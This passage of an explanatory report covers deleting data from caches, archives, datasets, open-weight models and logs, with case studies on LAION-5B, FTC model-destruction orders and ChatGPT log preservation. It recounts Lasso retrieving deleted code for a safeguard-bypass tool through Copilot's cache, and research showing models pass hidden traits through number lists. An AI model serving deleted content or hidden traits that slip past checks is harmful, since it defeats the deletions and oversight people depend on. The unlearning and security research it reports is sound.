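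In 2009 the Cambridge researchers uploaded a photo to 16 websites, noted its direct address on each, deleted it and checked the addresses for 30 days. Five sites, including Facebook, still served the photo at the end. Four removed it immediately. On two others it disappeared after six and 14 days, and the researchers suspected that these sites never sent a purge and waited for the photo to drop out of the cache. People deleted photos so rarely that the operators probably didn't think purging was worth the trouble.

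Most of the photo servers did not check who was requesting a photo, so anyone who had saved its address could open it. One commenter objected that the test measured the content delivery networks (CDNs) rather than the social networks, and that some CDNs had no delete command. The researchers replied that this was a design decision, and that half of the sites had got it right.

Facebook said in 2009 that it removed deleted photos from its own servers immediately. AFP's *Social networking sites 'keep deleted photos'* (2009) quotes a Facebook spokesman as saying that photo addresses on the content delivery network might still work "until they are overwritten", usually after a short period. Jacqui Cheng, a writer for the technology site Ars Technica, deleted a photo of herself in May 2009 as a test, and it was still online nearly 16 months later, according to NBC Bay Area's *It Takes 16 Months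 to Erase Your Questionable Photos Off Facebook*.

In February 2012, almost three years after Facebook had promised to look into the problem, eWeek reported that deleted photos were still available. Facebook admitted that its older systems had not always removed images from CDNs within a reasonable time. Gizmodo's *Your Deleted Facebook Photos Still Aren’t Really Deleted* reported that the company promised a replacement that would remove them within 45 days. Cheng suspected that Facebook had deleted her own photos only because she had written about them, so she also checked her readers' photos. That August she found that both her test photos and her readers' were disappearing, some within two days, according to Neowin's *Facebook now actually deletes photos*.

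A Facebook spokesperson said in a statement quoted by The Daily Dot that the fix included a maximum age of 30 days for CDN links. Engineers already knew how to set an ordinary expiry time like this in 2009, when other sites were removing photos within hours, so the delay had more to do with priorities than with technology.

### A search engine's copy in a chatbot's answer

In August 2024, a LinkedIn post claimed that OpenAI was training on private repositories from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and exposing their contents. *Wayback Copilot* (2025), by the security company Lasso, instead traces the claim to a repository that had once been public and that Microsoft's search engine Bing had indexed. ChatGPT, which searched the web through Bing, could find the repository's name but made up its contents.

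Lasso then found that Bing had also indexed one of Lasso's own repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake. GitHub returned an error for the page, but Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, returned the real contents, apparently from a copy in Bing's cache.

To see how common this was, Lasso used a public log of GitHub activity to list repositories that organisations had made public at some point in 2024, then picked out those that no longer opened. It extracted cached pages from Bing for 20,580 of these repositories, which belonged to 16,290 organisations. The pages contained more than 300 secret keys and access tokens. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that more than 20,000 repositories were accessible through Copilot, but Lasso counted repositories with pages in Bing's cache and describes only a few tests of Copilot itself.

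Lasso notified Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated the problem "low severity" and called the caching acceptable, but within two weeks it removed the links to cached pages from Bing and closed the address that served them. Copilot could still read the cache. On 14 January 2025, Lasso got Copilot to return code for a tool that bypassed the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, even though the repository containing the code was no longer on GitHub.

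Microsoft's view of the caching is defensible, since the pages were public when Bing copied them and search engines have long kept such copies. Its fix is harder to defend, because it stopped people from opening the copies but let a chatbot access them and repeat their contents. This is logical deletion applied to only one means of access, as when OpenAI blocked certain names in its app but not in its API.

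The case also shows how easily a cache can be mistaken for memorisation. A chatbot that repeats a deleted page may have the text in its weights, or it may have just retrieved a cached copy. If it retrieved a copy, purging the cache would solve the problem and retraining would not. A developer who gets a complaint from the patient should therefore first repeat her question with web search turned off.

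Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace their exposed keys, which makes any surviving copies of the old ones useless. The patient can't protect herself this way because she can't replace her diagnosis.

### Archives and forks

Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save pages so that people can read them after the originals are gone. On GitHub, anyone can fork a public repository, or copy it to their own account, and public forks remain when the owner deletes the original. Programmers who download a repository normally get its whole history, including files the owner has since removed.

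These copies have no expiry time, and the owner can't purge them. The owner can only ask each holder to delete them, if the holders can be found. There are also good reasons to keep some of them. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) cites an argument by the researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen that people need access to the datasets behind systems used in everyday life to study the assumptions built into them. The paper also provides the best evidence of what happens when a dataset's creators try to withdraw it.

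### Two datasets that researchers kept using

MS-Celeb-1M was a collection of about 10 million photos that Microsoft researchers released in 2016 for work on face recognition. Many of the "celebrities" in it were fairly ordinary people. DukeMTMC came from eight surveillance cameras that had filmed people on Duke University's campus without their consent. Their creators took both datasets offline in 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace and a report in the Financial Times drew attention to them.

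Peng and colleagues collected papers that cited these datasets or others made from them, and read a fifth of the papers to see which data the researchers had used. They also searched for surviving copies.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org | None found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
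| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Of these, uses of the original | 11 | 1 |
| Uses of derived datasets | 17 | 72 |
| Uses of trained models | 26 | 0 |

Scaling this up to all the papers gives more than 600 uses in the year after the withdrawals. Some of that research had probably begun before the datasets were withdrawn, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ignored the withdrawal. But Peng and colleagues treat their counts as a minimum, because they couldn't find every derived dataset or every paper.

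Withdrawing the originals had little effect because few researchers used them directly. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 63 were of a single derived dataset, which other researchers had made by cropping the pictures for a related task. That dataset stayed online after the original was withdrawn. Almost half of the uses of MS-Celeb-1M were of models already trained on the photos, which researchers could use without having the photos.

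*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found earlier. Part of the drop may come from a less thorough search. The later study relied on a web search for the dataset's name, whereas Peng and colleagues had looked for particular kinds of model known to use the photos.

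The creators also did little to tell people to stop using the data. Microsoft said that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper, but not on the dataset's website, which went offline. Users then asked on Reddit where they could still get the data. Microsoft's licence prohibited passing the photos on, but it disappeared with the website, and Peng and colleagues could find it only in an archived copy.

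Microsoft and Duke left no notice, like a database's tombstone, to tell people with old copies about the deletion. The creators of another dataset, Tiny Images, did better by keeping a page online that asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Peng and colleagues recommend such notices wherever a dataset or its derivatives remain available, and they want conferences to make authors check whether their data has been withdrawn.

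### Correcting a dataset of five billion links

LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, was a list of more than five billion captions and links to pictures on the web. Developers used it to train image generators. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, in which he compared the pictures with records of known child sexual abuse material. He found 1,008 working links to images that were, or probably were, such material. LAION took the dataset offline the same day and urged everyone who had it to delete or clean their copies.

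LAION (2024) describes how it made the corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, released on 30 August 2024. Child protection organisations supplied fingerprints of more than 16 million known images and links. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had already computed for its own entries, so it never had to open a suspicious link. It removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably already dead. It also removed links Human Rights Watch had reported because some of the pictures revealed private information about children.

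LAION couldn't publish a list of the 2,236 suspected abuse links, because that would have been a directory of illegal material. It used a much broader filter instead and removed about 65 million entries in all. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the entries that the new version lacks. Only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries is a suspected abuse link, a proportion LAION considers low enough to keep those links hidden.

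The forum's list of deletions for restored backups raises the same difficulty, and so would a corrected web crawl. If the organisation behind the crawl published a new version with only the patient's post removed, anyone with both versions could find the post by comparing them. To hide it, the organisation would have to remove many unrelated pages too, or wait until it had many deletion requests to carry out together.

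The correction is also limited because LAION distributed links rather than pictures, and developers downloaded the pictures themselves. Removing a link from the list doesn't delete a developer's copy of the picture unless the developer checks it against the corrected list and deletes it. Neither step changes a model that has already been trained on the picture.

### Models trained on the first version

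PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the Stanford researchers had advised people to stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B "where feasible". The best known of these models was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that the company Runway had released in 2022. In August 2024 it was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports more than 6 million downloads in a month. The number of users was probably much smaller, because software often downloads a model automatically.

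Late that month the model disappeared from Hugging Face. The article suggests that its authors' earlier questions to Hugging Face and Runway might have been the reason. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. So neither company publicly gave the training data as the reason, just as Microsoft had avoided doing with MS-Celeb-1M.

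The model remained on another sharing site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models built on it. A Civitai spokesperson said the company did not know what data Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Users also put it back on Hugging Face. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one upload as a mirror of the deprecated original, and *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes another as an "archival re-upload", made after Runway took its page down.

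Announcing a removal can prompt people to make copies. When Civitai said in 2025 that it would ban models made to imitate real people, it gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord and moved the models to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found hundreds of people still sharing removed models there. A grace period is useful when a database needs time to spread a deletion, but here it gave opponents of the deletion time to make copies.

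### Why nobody can recall released weights

Suppose the AI developer in the patient's case released its model as open weights, then retrained it without her post. The developer can publish the new file and delete the old one from its own page, but people who have already downloaded the old file keep it, and it works without any connection to the developer. Their copies have no expiry time, and the developer has no address to send a purge to.

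The corrected version therefore reaches only people who choose it, and they may have reasons not to. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, said it had used filtered data for its later models, but people downloaded version 1.5 millions of times after those models came out. Anyone who has built tools or fine-tunes on a model would have to test or remake them for its replacement. By contrast, someone with an old copy of LAION-5B can delete the affected entries and keep the rest.

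A developer's licence could require users to delete old versions, but such terms easily get lost as copies spread. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on it, and only three stated a non-commercial restriction.

Model weights pose the same problem as datasets because they are ordinary files that people can copy. The problem is more serious for models because people who have a copy can't remove one person's data from it, even if they want to. They can add an output filter, but they can also remove any filter that is already there.

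### Telling people who have a copy

If the released weights contain the patient's personal data, the AI developer has the same duty as the forum to pass on an erasure request under Articles 17(2) and 19 of the GDPR. Whether the weights contain personal data may depend on whether anyone can extract it. The patient can also ask the developer who received the data.

A company that receives such a notice must assess whether it also has a duty to erase. A hobbyist who runs the model at home may have no such duty, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities.

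Unlike the developer, a site that hosts models can take down copies that other users have uploaded, leave a notice in place of the model, and compare new uploads with a fingerprint of the withdrawn file. But the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single weight, so it won't match a quantised or fine-tuned copy. The host also can't delete anything from its users' computers.

A publisher can't notify people who hold copies if it allows anonymous downloads, as Hugging Face does for most models. LAION instead requires users to state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading Re-LAION-5B, so it can contact those who got the corrected dataset from its own page. For riskier datasets, Peng and colleagues suggest deciding on each access request individually.

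Developers could require people to identify themselves before downloading open weights, which would make the duties to notify recipients much more practical. But this would put off some legitimate users and require the host to keep personal data about everyone who downloads a model. The list of recipients would also become incomplete as soon as one of them uploaded the file elsewhere.

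## Fine-tuned and distilled models, and how far a deletion order reaches

People who download a model often use it to make other models and publish those too. If the AI developer released a model trained on the epilepsy patient's post, the post may also have influenced models the developer has never heard of.

### How models descend from other models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of these, 18 came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own. Some other families reached nearly 40 generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on the site went to models at least two steps removed from an original.

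Descendants are made in several ways, and correcting the parent changes none of them:

| Descendant | How people make it | What it keeps after the parent is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Train a copy of the parent further on new data | The old weights, as modified by the new training |
| Adapter | Train a small add-on and leave the parent's weights alone | Only the add-on, which still runs on any old copy of the parent |
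| Merge | Combine the weights of two or more models | A share of the old parent's weights |
| Quantised copy | Store the parent's weights with fewer digits | The old weights, rounded |
| Student | Train another model on the parent's outputs | Whatever it learned from those outputs |

A cascading delete works in a database because each dependent record points to the record it depends on. A fine-tuned model has no such pointer. Its weights are θ_child = θ_parent + Δ, where Δ is the change from the extra training, and the file stores only the sum. The parent's developer could publish the difference between the old and corrected parent for others to add to their fine-tunes. This might work if the developer corrected the parent by lightly adjusting its weights, though that mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. It wouldn't work if the developer retrained the parent from new random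 weights, because the individual weights of the two models would no longer correspond.

Adapters do depend on their parent. The most common kind, LoRA, changes a block of weights W₀ like this:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B·A

B and A are two thin tables of numbers, r is their width (the "rank"), and α sets the strength of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it contains only 65,536 numbers. The adapter doesn't work without W₀, so if every copy of the parent model disappeared, its adapters would stop working too. But people can keep old copies of an open-weight model.

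The family trees are also incomplete. Laufer and colleagues could count only relationships that uploaders had logged, and the four kinds they traced (fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies) don't include distilled models. On average, a parent model's description is about twice as long as its child's, and about 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, often a more permissive one. A notice about withdrawn data on the parent's page could easily be missing from the child's. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) proposes a way to prove descent by examining the models themselves, which would help when nobody has logged it.

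### When students teach their teacher

A descendant can even restore what its parent has lost. *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (2026) considers a group of models that keep learning from each other's outputs. It describes how much of the removed data's effect remains in each model with

r[t+1] = W[t] · r[t]

where r[t] lists the remaining fractions at round t, and the table W[t] gives the share that each model inherits from every other model and keeps of its own.

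Suppose that in each round a teacher keeps 80% of its own remainder and takes on 20% of its student's, while the student keeps 70% and takes on 30% of the teacher's. The developer corrects only the teacher, so the teacher starts at 0 and the student at 1. The teacher rises to 0.2 after one round and 0.3 after two. Cassandra's third machine caused the same problem when it missed a deletion and gave the post back to the others. The remedy is similar too, since the developer has to correct every model still taking part in the exchange. Ordinary distillation runs only from teacher to student, so it doesn't have this problem unless the developer later trains on the student's answers.

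### What a student picks up

In soft distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, while in hard distillation it learns only from the text the teacher generated. The second company in the patient's case used hard distillation because it had only the first model's answers.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher model with 12 billion weights on a million web passages. They trained two models with 1.4 billion weights on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and the other, the student, to imitate the teacher's probabilities (soft distillation). The ordinary model could continue 0.17% of the passages word for word, and the student 0.07%. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the student memorised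 18 of these. Hard distillation passed on 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorised passages as soft distillation.

These figures are encouraging, but both small models were trained on the passages, so the results don't show what a student can learn about text it wasn't trained on. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested this with tiny networks. They trained a teacher on random points, each with one of three random labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. They then trained a student on 60% of the points, using the teacher's probabilities for each label. The student labelled about 50% of the remaining points correctly, against about 30% for a network trained on only the plain labels. In some other set-ups, the student labelled all the remaining points correctly.

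This is possible because probabilities carry information about the teacher as a whole. If a teacher is a simple linear formula with 100 unknown weights, 100 exact outputs can be enough to solve for all of them, and whoever has the weights also has everything the teacher memorised. Language models are far more complicated, but Behrens and Zdeborová found some leakage in GPT-2, an early one, too. The patient's story is more likely to reach the student as ordinary text, which happens if the teacher repeats it in an answer and the second company trains on that answer.

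### A fresh student of a suppressed model

Distillation can also help to remove information. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They aimed to remove the Korean from this model, and trained a second model on the English alone for comparison.

In a first, idealised test, researchers adjusted a bilingual model until its outputs matched those of an English-only model almost exactly. When they trained both on Korean, the adjusted model learned it much faster. They also trained a student model with random starting weights to match the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So two models can behave almost identically and still differ in what their weights contain.

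A real developer has no clean model to copy. The researchers therefore suppressed the Korean with three unlearning methods, including RMU, and trained a fresh student on the outputs of each suppressed model. They then tried to restore the Korean with 500 steps of training at ten learning rates, and judged each model by its fastest recovery. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some resisted almost as well as a model never trained on Korean.

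The result depended on the teacher. In a second experiment, the aim was to remove multiplication and division from a larger model but keep addition and subtraction. A method that makes the model as uncertain as possible left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from the RMU model was easier to retrain.

The students also read the Korean text, but learned from the teacher's uninformative predictions instead of the actual next words. Lee and colleagues therefore had to label less than 0.01% of the training data as Korean or English, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. This is useful when nobody can find every copy of a text, but the students could still learn the contents of any copy that the teacher predicts well.

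Training a fresh student took as many steps as the original training, so it saved no computation compared with retraining. A cheaper version damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it, then repairs it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

N is random noise of the size used to initialize a new model's weights, β scales the noise, and α sets the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 plus a little noise. More damage makes the removal more robust but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. If that ratio held for a model that takes 10,000 chips about 18 days to retrain, the removal would still take the same chips 11 to 14 days.

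The method worked less well on Gemma 2, an existing model with 2 billion weights, from which the researchers tried to remove dangerous biological and cyber knowledge. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and usefulness. The researchers suspect they didn't repair the model enough, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. They removed broad abilities, not individual records, so the study doesn't show that the method would work for one forum post.

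The fresh or damaged starting weights are essential. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) uses two small models to steer a large one away from unwanted content, then trains the large model to imitate its steered self. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has been instructed to act as if it never knew the subject. Both methods do well on unlearning benchmarks, but in each the student starts with all the original knowledge, like the adjusted bilingual model that quickly relearned Korean.

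### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In 2025, Alex Cloud, who also worked on the Korean study, and other researchers described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. In some cases, the student then named cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

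Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when the two had started from different random weights. Their theory explains why. Suppose the teacher got its trait through a small change Δ to its weights, and the student starts from the weights the teacher had before. For a simple measure of error, one small step of imitation moves the student by

δ = η · Jᵀ·J·Δ, so that δ·Δ = η · ‖J·Δ‖² ≥ 0

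J measures how the outputs on the number lists respond to each weight, and η is the length of the step. The product δ·Δ is positive when the student moves in the teacher's direction. Because the product equals a square, it cannot be negative, whatever the lists are about. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher's, J differs between the two models and the guarantee no longer holds.

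Later results mostly support this condition but make it less strict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer from a teacher in the OLMo family to a student in the Qwen family, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer without shared starting weights. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

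Soft distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, weakened the condition further. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in the researchers' small models a shared origin gave no consistent advantage. Some of the signal also lies in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only their frequencies, these still produced 40–92% of the effect in one family of models.

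The effect is fragile in other ways. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the numbers under its standard instructions, it named wolves in up to 50% of its answers. With the instructions removed, it did so in about 13%, compared with 9% before any fine-tuning. They found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect is typically absent in that case. But Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model by training all the weights, so it is not purely an artefact of adapters.

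### Why both can be true

A student model learns from what shows up in its teacher's outputs. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changed which numbers it generated. The suppressed model's knowledge of Korean barely affected its outputs, so the student had little to copy.

The student's starting weights also matter. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher's original model, its weights already encode information about cats, and a small change is enough to produce a preference for them. Learning Korean from random weights would take far more information than learning a preference for one animal.

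The patient's case is somewhere between these. One fact about her is far less information than a language, so a slight trace in the teacher's outputs might be enough to pass it on. Gradient ascent sometimes pushes the right answer to the bottom of the teacher's ranking of possible answers, which gives it away, and a student trained on the full ranking might learn to put it there too. The experiments with Korean don't test this. A developer who wants to use distillation for removal should therefore start with random weights and check the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. Retraining without the post is still safer, and takes about as much compute as training a fresh student.

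### Orders to destroy models

Many technical steps separate the patient's post from the student model, and the law may not extend as far as that model. The clearest orders to destroy models come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive and unfair business practices.

The FTC's first order of this kind concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. The final order, from December 2019, covered the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", derived even partly from the data. The company had ten days to destroy all of it and to name, under oath, everyone with whom it had shared any of it. The company's former chief executive and the quiz's developer had already agreed to settlements that, according to the FTC's opinion in the case, also required them to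 destroy derived algorithms.

The order against Everalbum became better known. Its app, Ever, stored people's photos, and the company used some of them to develop face recognition for business customers. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about this and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Under the settlement, announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users. The Cambridge Analytica cases had already required the deletion of intellectual property as well as data, although the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) described the Everalbum settlement as apparently the first to do so.

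Two later cases followed the same pattern. In March 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled charges that they had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. They had to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms developed with the data. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled charges over a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the photos and any models derived from them, and tell other companies that held the photos or models to delete them too.

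The phrase "in whole or in part" makes these orders broad. They would clearly cover a fine-tune of Everalbum's model, because its weights come partly from the users' photos. A student is a harder case, because its developer could argue that the student learned only from the teacher's outputs and never from the photos. That argument would be weaker under the Cambridge Analytica order, which covers anything that *originated* in part from the data.

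Who holds the model matters even more than the order's wording. An order binds the company it names and those acting with it. If a second company independently trained a student model on the first company's outputs, the FTC would normally need a separate case against the second company. Rite Aid's duty to tell others closely resembles the GDPR's duty to notify recipients and has the same limits.

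There is little public evidence that companies have complied with these orders. Cambridge Analytica had declared bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint (FTC, 2019), so its ten-day deadline was largely symbolic. Rite Aid was also in bankruptcy proceedings when it settled. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that Everalbum had to file a compliance report after one year, and that the FTC promised to make it public. But such a report is the company's own account, and nobody can use it to confirm that every copy of a model, and every model derived from it, is gone. Everalbum had by then renamed itself Paravision and said that its newest model used no data from Ever users, so the order may have affected only its older products.

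### Whether weights contain personal data

In Europe, the GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data, so it applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't contain personal data. In its view, the weights record relationships between fragments of words, and storing them doesn't process anyone's data. The authority said people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. It also concluded that unlawful training doesn't by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

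The EDPB took another view in its Opinion 28/2024, issued that December. It said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant both that somebody could extract the data of people in the training set directly from it and that ordinary queries could reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

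The EDPB's test fits the evidence better, because models memorise some passages almost completely and others not at all. Hamburg's description of the weights is accurate, but it would apply equally to a model that can reproduce most of a novel. The EDPB's test is hard to apply, though, because a failed attack rules out only that attack, and the answer may change when somebody publishes a better attack.

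In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board. It held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people, but not necessarily for one that can't. By the same reasoning, a model's weights might be personal data for the developer, which still has the training text, but not for a hobbyist who downloaded them.

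In November 2025, two courts disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. London's High Court ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because the model didn't store the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a Munich court ruled for the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI. It held that the model contained the song lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts, even if it stored them only as numerical probabilities. The facts differed, since the lyrics were easy to extract, and neither ruling decides what counts as personal data. But the Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's, and it would help the patient only if the model could repeat her post.

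### Whether to destroy a whole model

The EDPB's opinion allows regulators to order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete some or all of the training data, or the model itself, if the measure is proportionate. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its later use.

The main argument for destroying models is that a company that only pays a fine or deletes the data keeps what it gained. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum settlement a "course correction" because the company couldn't keep the benefits of its alleged deception. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* contrasts the settlement with the earlier case against Google and YouTube over children's data, in which the companies kept what they had developed. Sorenson, writing for a Harvard law journal, reports that the FTC's former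 chief technologist Ashkan Soltani called the new requirement a "significant precedent". Another argument for deleting the whole file is that unlearning is unreliable.

But destroying a model also removes everything it learned lawfully, and it harms users and businesses that did nothing wrong. It doesn't remove models that others have already derived from it, so a company could lose its model while competitors keep using student models trained on it. Destruction orders may also put companies that keep honest records at a disadvantage, since an order is easier to enforce against a company that can prove which models used the data than against one that kept no such records.

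The remedy makes most sense when a model was trained mainly on unlawfully obtained data, as with a face recognition model built on users' photos. In the cases against Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid, the companies had collected the data themselves for particular products. Destroying a general language model because one forum post was among its trillions of training tokens would be hard to call proportionate. For the patient, a regulator could instead order the developer to replace the model by a fixed date with one trained without her post. The order could set the same deadline for the developer's own fine-tunes and students, which are the only descendants the developer can delete.

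## Logs, and legal orders to keep them

Courts and regulators sometimes order a company to destroy data or to keep data it was about to destroy. The largest AI dispute over keeping data concerns logs of ChatGPT conversations. The epilepsy patient's details are in a similar log because a stranger asked a chatbot about her medication and the provider stored the reply.

### How a log brings a deleted record back

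Companies use logs to recover databases after crashes and to trace break-ins. AI companies that charge by the token also use them to count tokens, and their engineers read logged conversations to find out where the chatbot fails. A log is reliable only if it shows what happened at the time, so programs add new entries and almost never change old ones.

The forum's database log might contain these entries:

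1. Create post 8841: "I had a seizure at work and told my boss it was low blood sugar."
2. Create reply 8842 to post 8841.
3. Delete post 8841.

Carrying out these entries in order produces the database's contents. Deleting the post adds a third entry and leaves the first unchanged, so anyone who replays only the first two gets the post back. Many databases offer this as a feature, called point-in-time recovery. Facebook's engineers used recovery logs to restore the Instagram photos that users had deleted by accident. An intruder could read the post without replaying the log, because entry 1 contains the patient's words.

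Logs of page requests don't contain the posts, but they do contain web addresses, which often include the words somebody searched for. A request log could therefore show that the patient's account had looked up "epilepsy driving licence". The forum can limit the risk by deleting whole log files after a few weeks, much as it lets backups expire, and by recording less. Billing, for example, requires the number of tokens in a conversation but not the text.

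### The transcripts Amazon kept

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, stored both recordings and written transcripts of what people said to it. In May 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking children's privacy law. They alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it removed the audio but kept transcripts in some of its databases. It also allegedly kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion. Amazon kept recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition.

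Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and to delete the accounts of children who no longer used Alexa. It also had to tell users about its retention and deletion practices. If a user asks Amazon to delete voice or location data, the company may not use those data to create or improve any product built from data, including algorithms. Unlike the Everalbum settlement, which required the destruction of face recognition models, the announced terms did not require Amazon to destroy speech models it had already trained.

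For most purposes, a transcript reveals as much as the recording. Engineers who treat the audio as the record and the text as a by-product can correctly delete the audio from one database and still keep nearly everything the parent wanted deleted.

### An order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. Other publishers sued too, and a court in Manhattan now handles the cases together. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had repeated their articles to users.

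OpenAI's normal rule is to remove a deleted chat from the user's account immediately and from its systems within 30 days. But a company facing a lawsuit in the United States must keep relevant evidence, a duty known as a legal hold. OpenAI and the news publishers suing it both cite a 2003 decision on this duty, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' joint filing, relies on the decision's requirement that a company suspend routine deletion, while OpenAI (2025) relies on its statement that a company need not preserve every email.

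In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. She felt she never got a clear answer. In an *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May, she told OpenAI to keep and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI objected that it already held tens of billions of conversations and that nothing suggested the deleted ones were different. A second *Order* (Wang, 2025), three days later, explains that the judge was not satisfied because someone who had used ChatGPT to get around The Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence.

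Deletion could distort any sample of what remains. Suppose 60 chats in every million contain a copied article, in line with a publishers' estimate that 0.006% of the data might be relevant. If users delete 10% of ordinary chats but half of those containing a copied article, a sample of the remaining chats would contain about 33 per million. The rate would stay at 60 if users deleted both kinds equally often.

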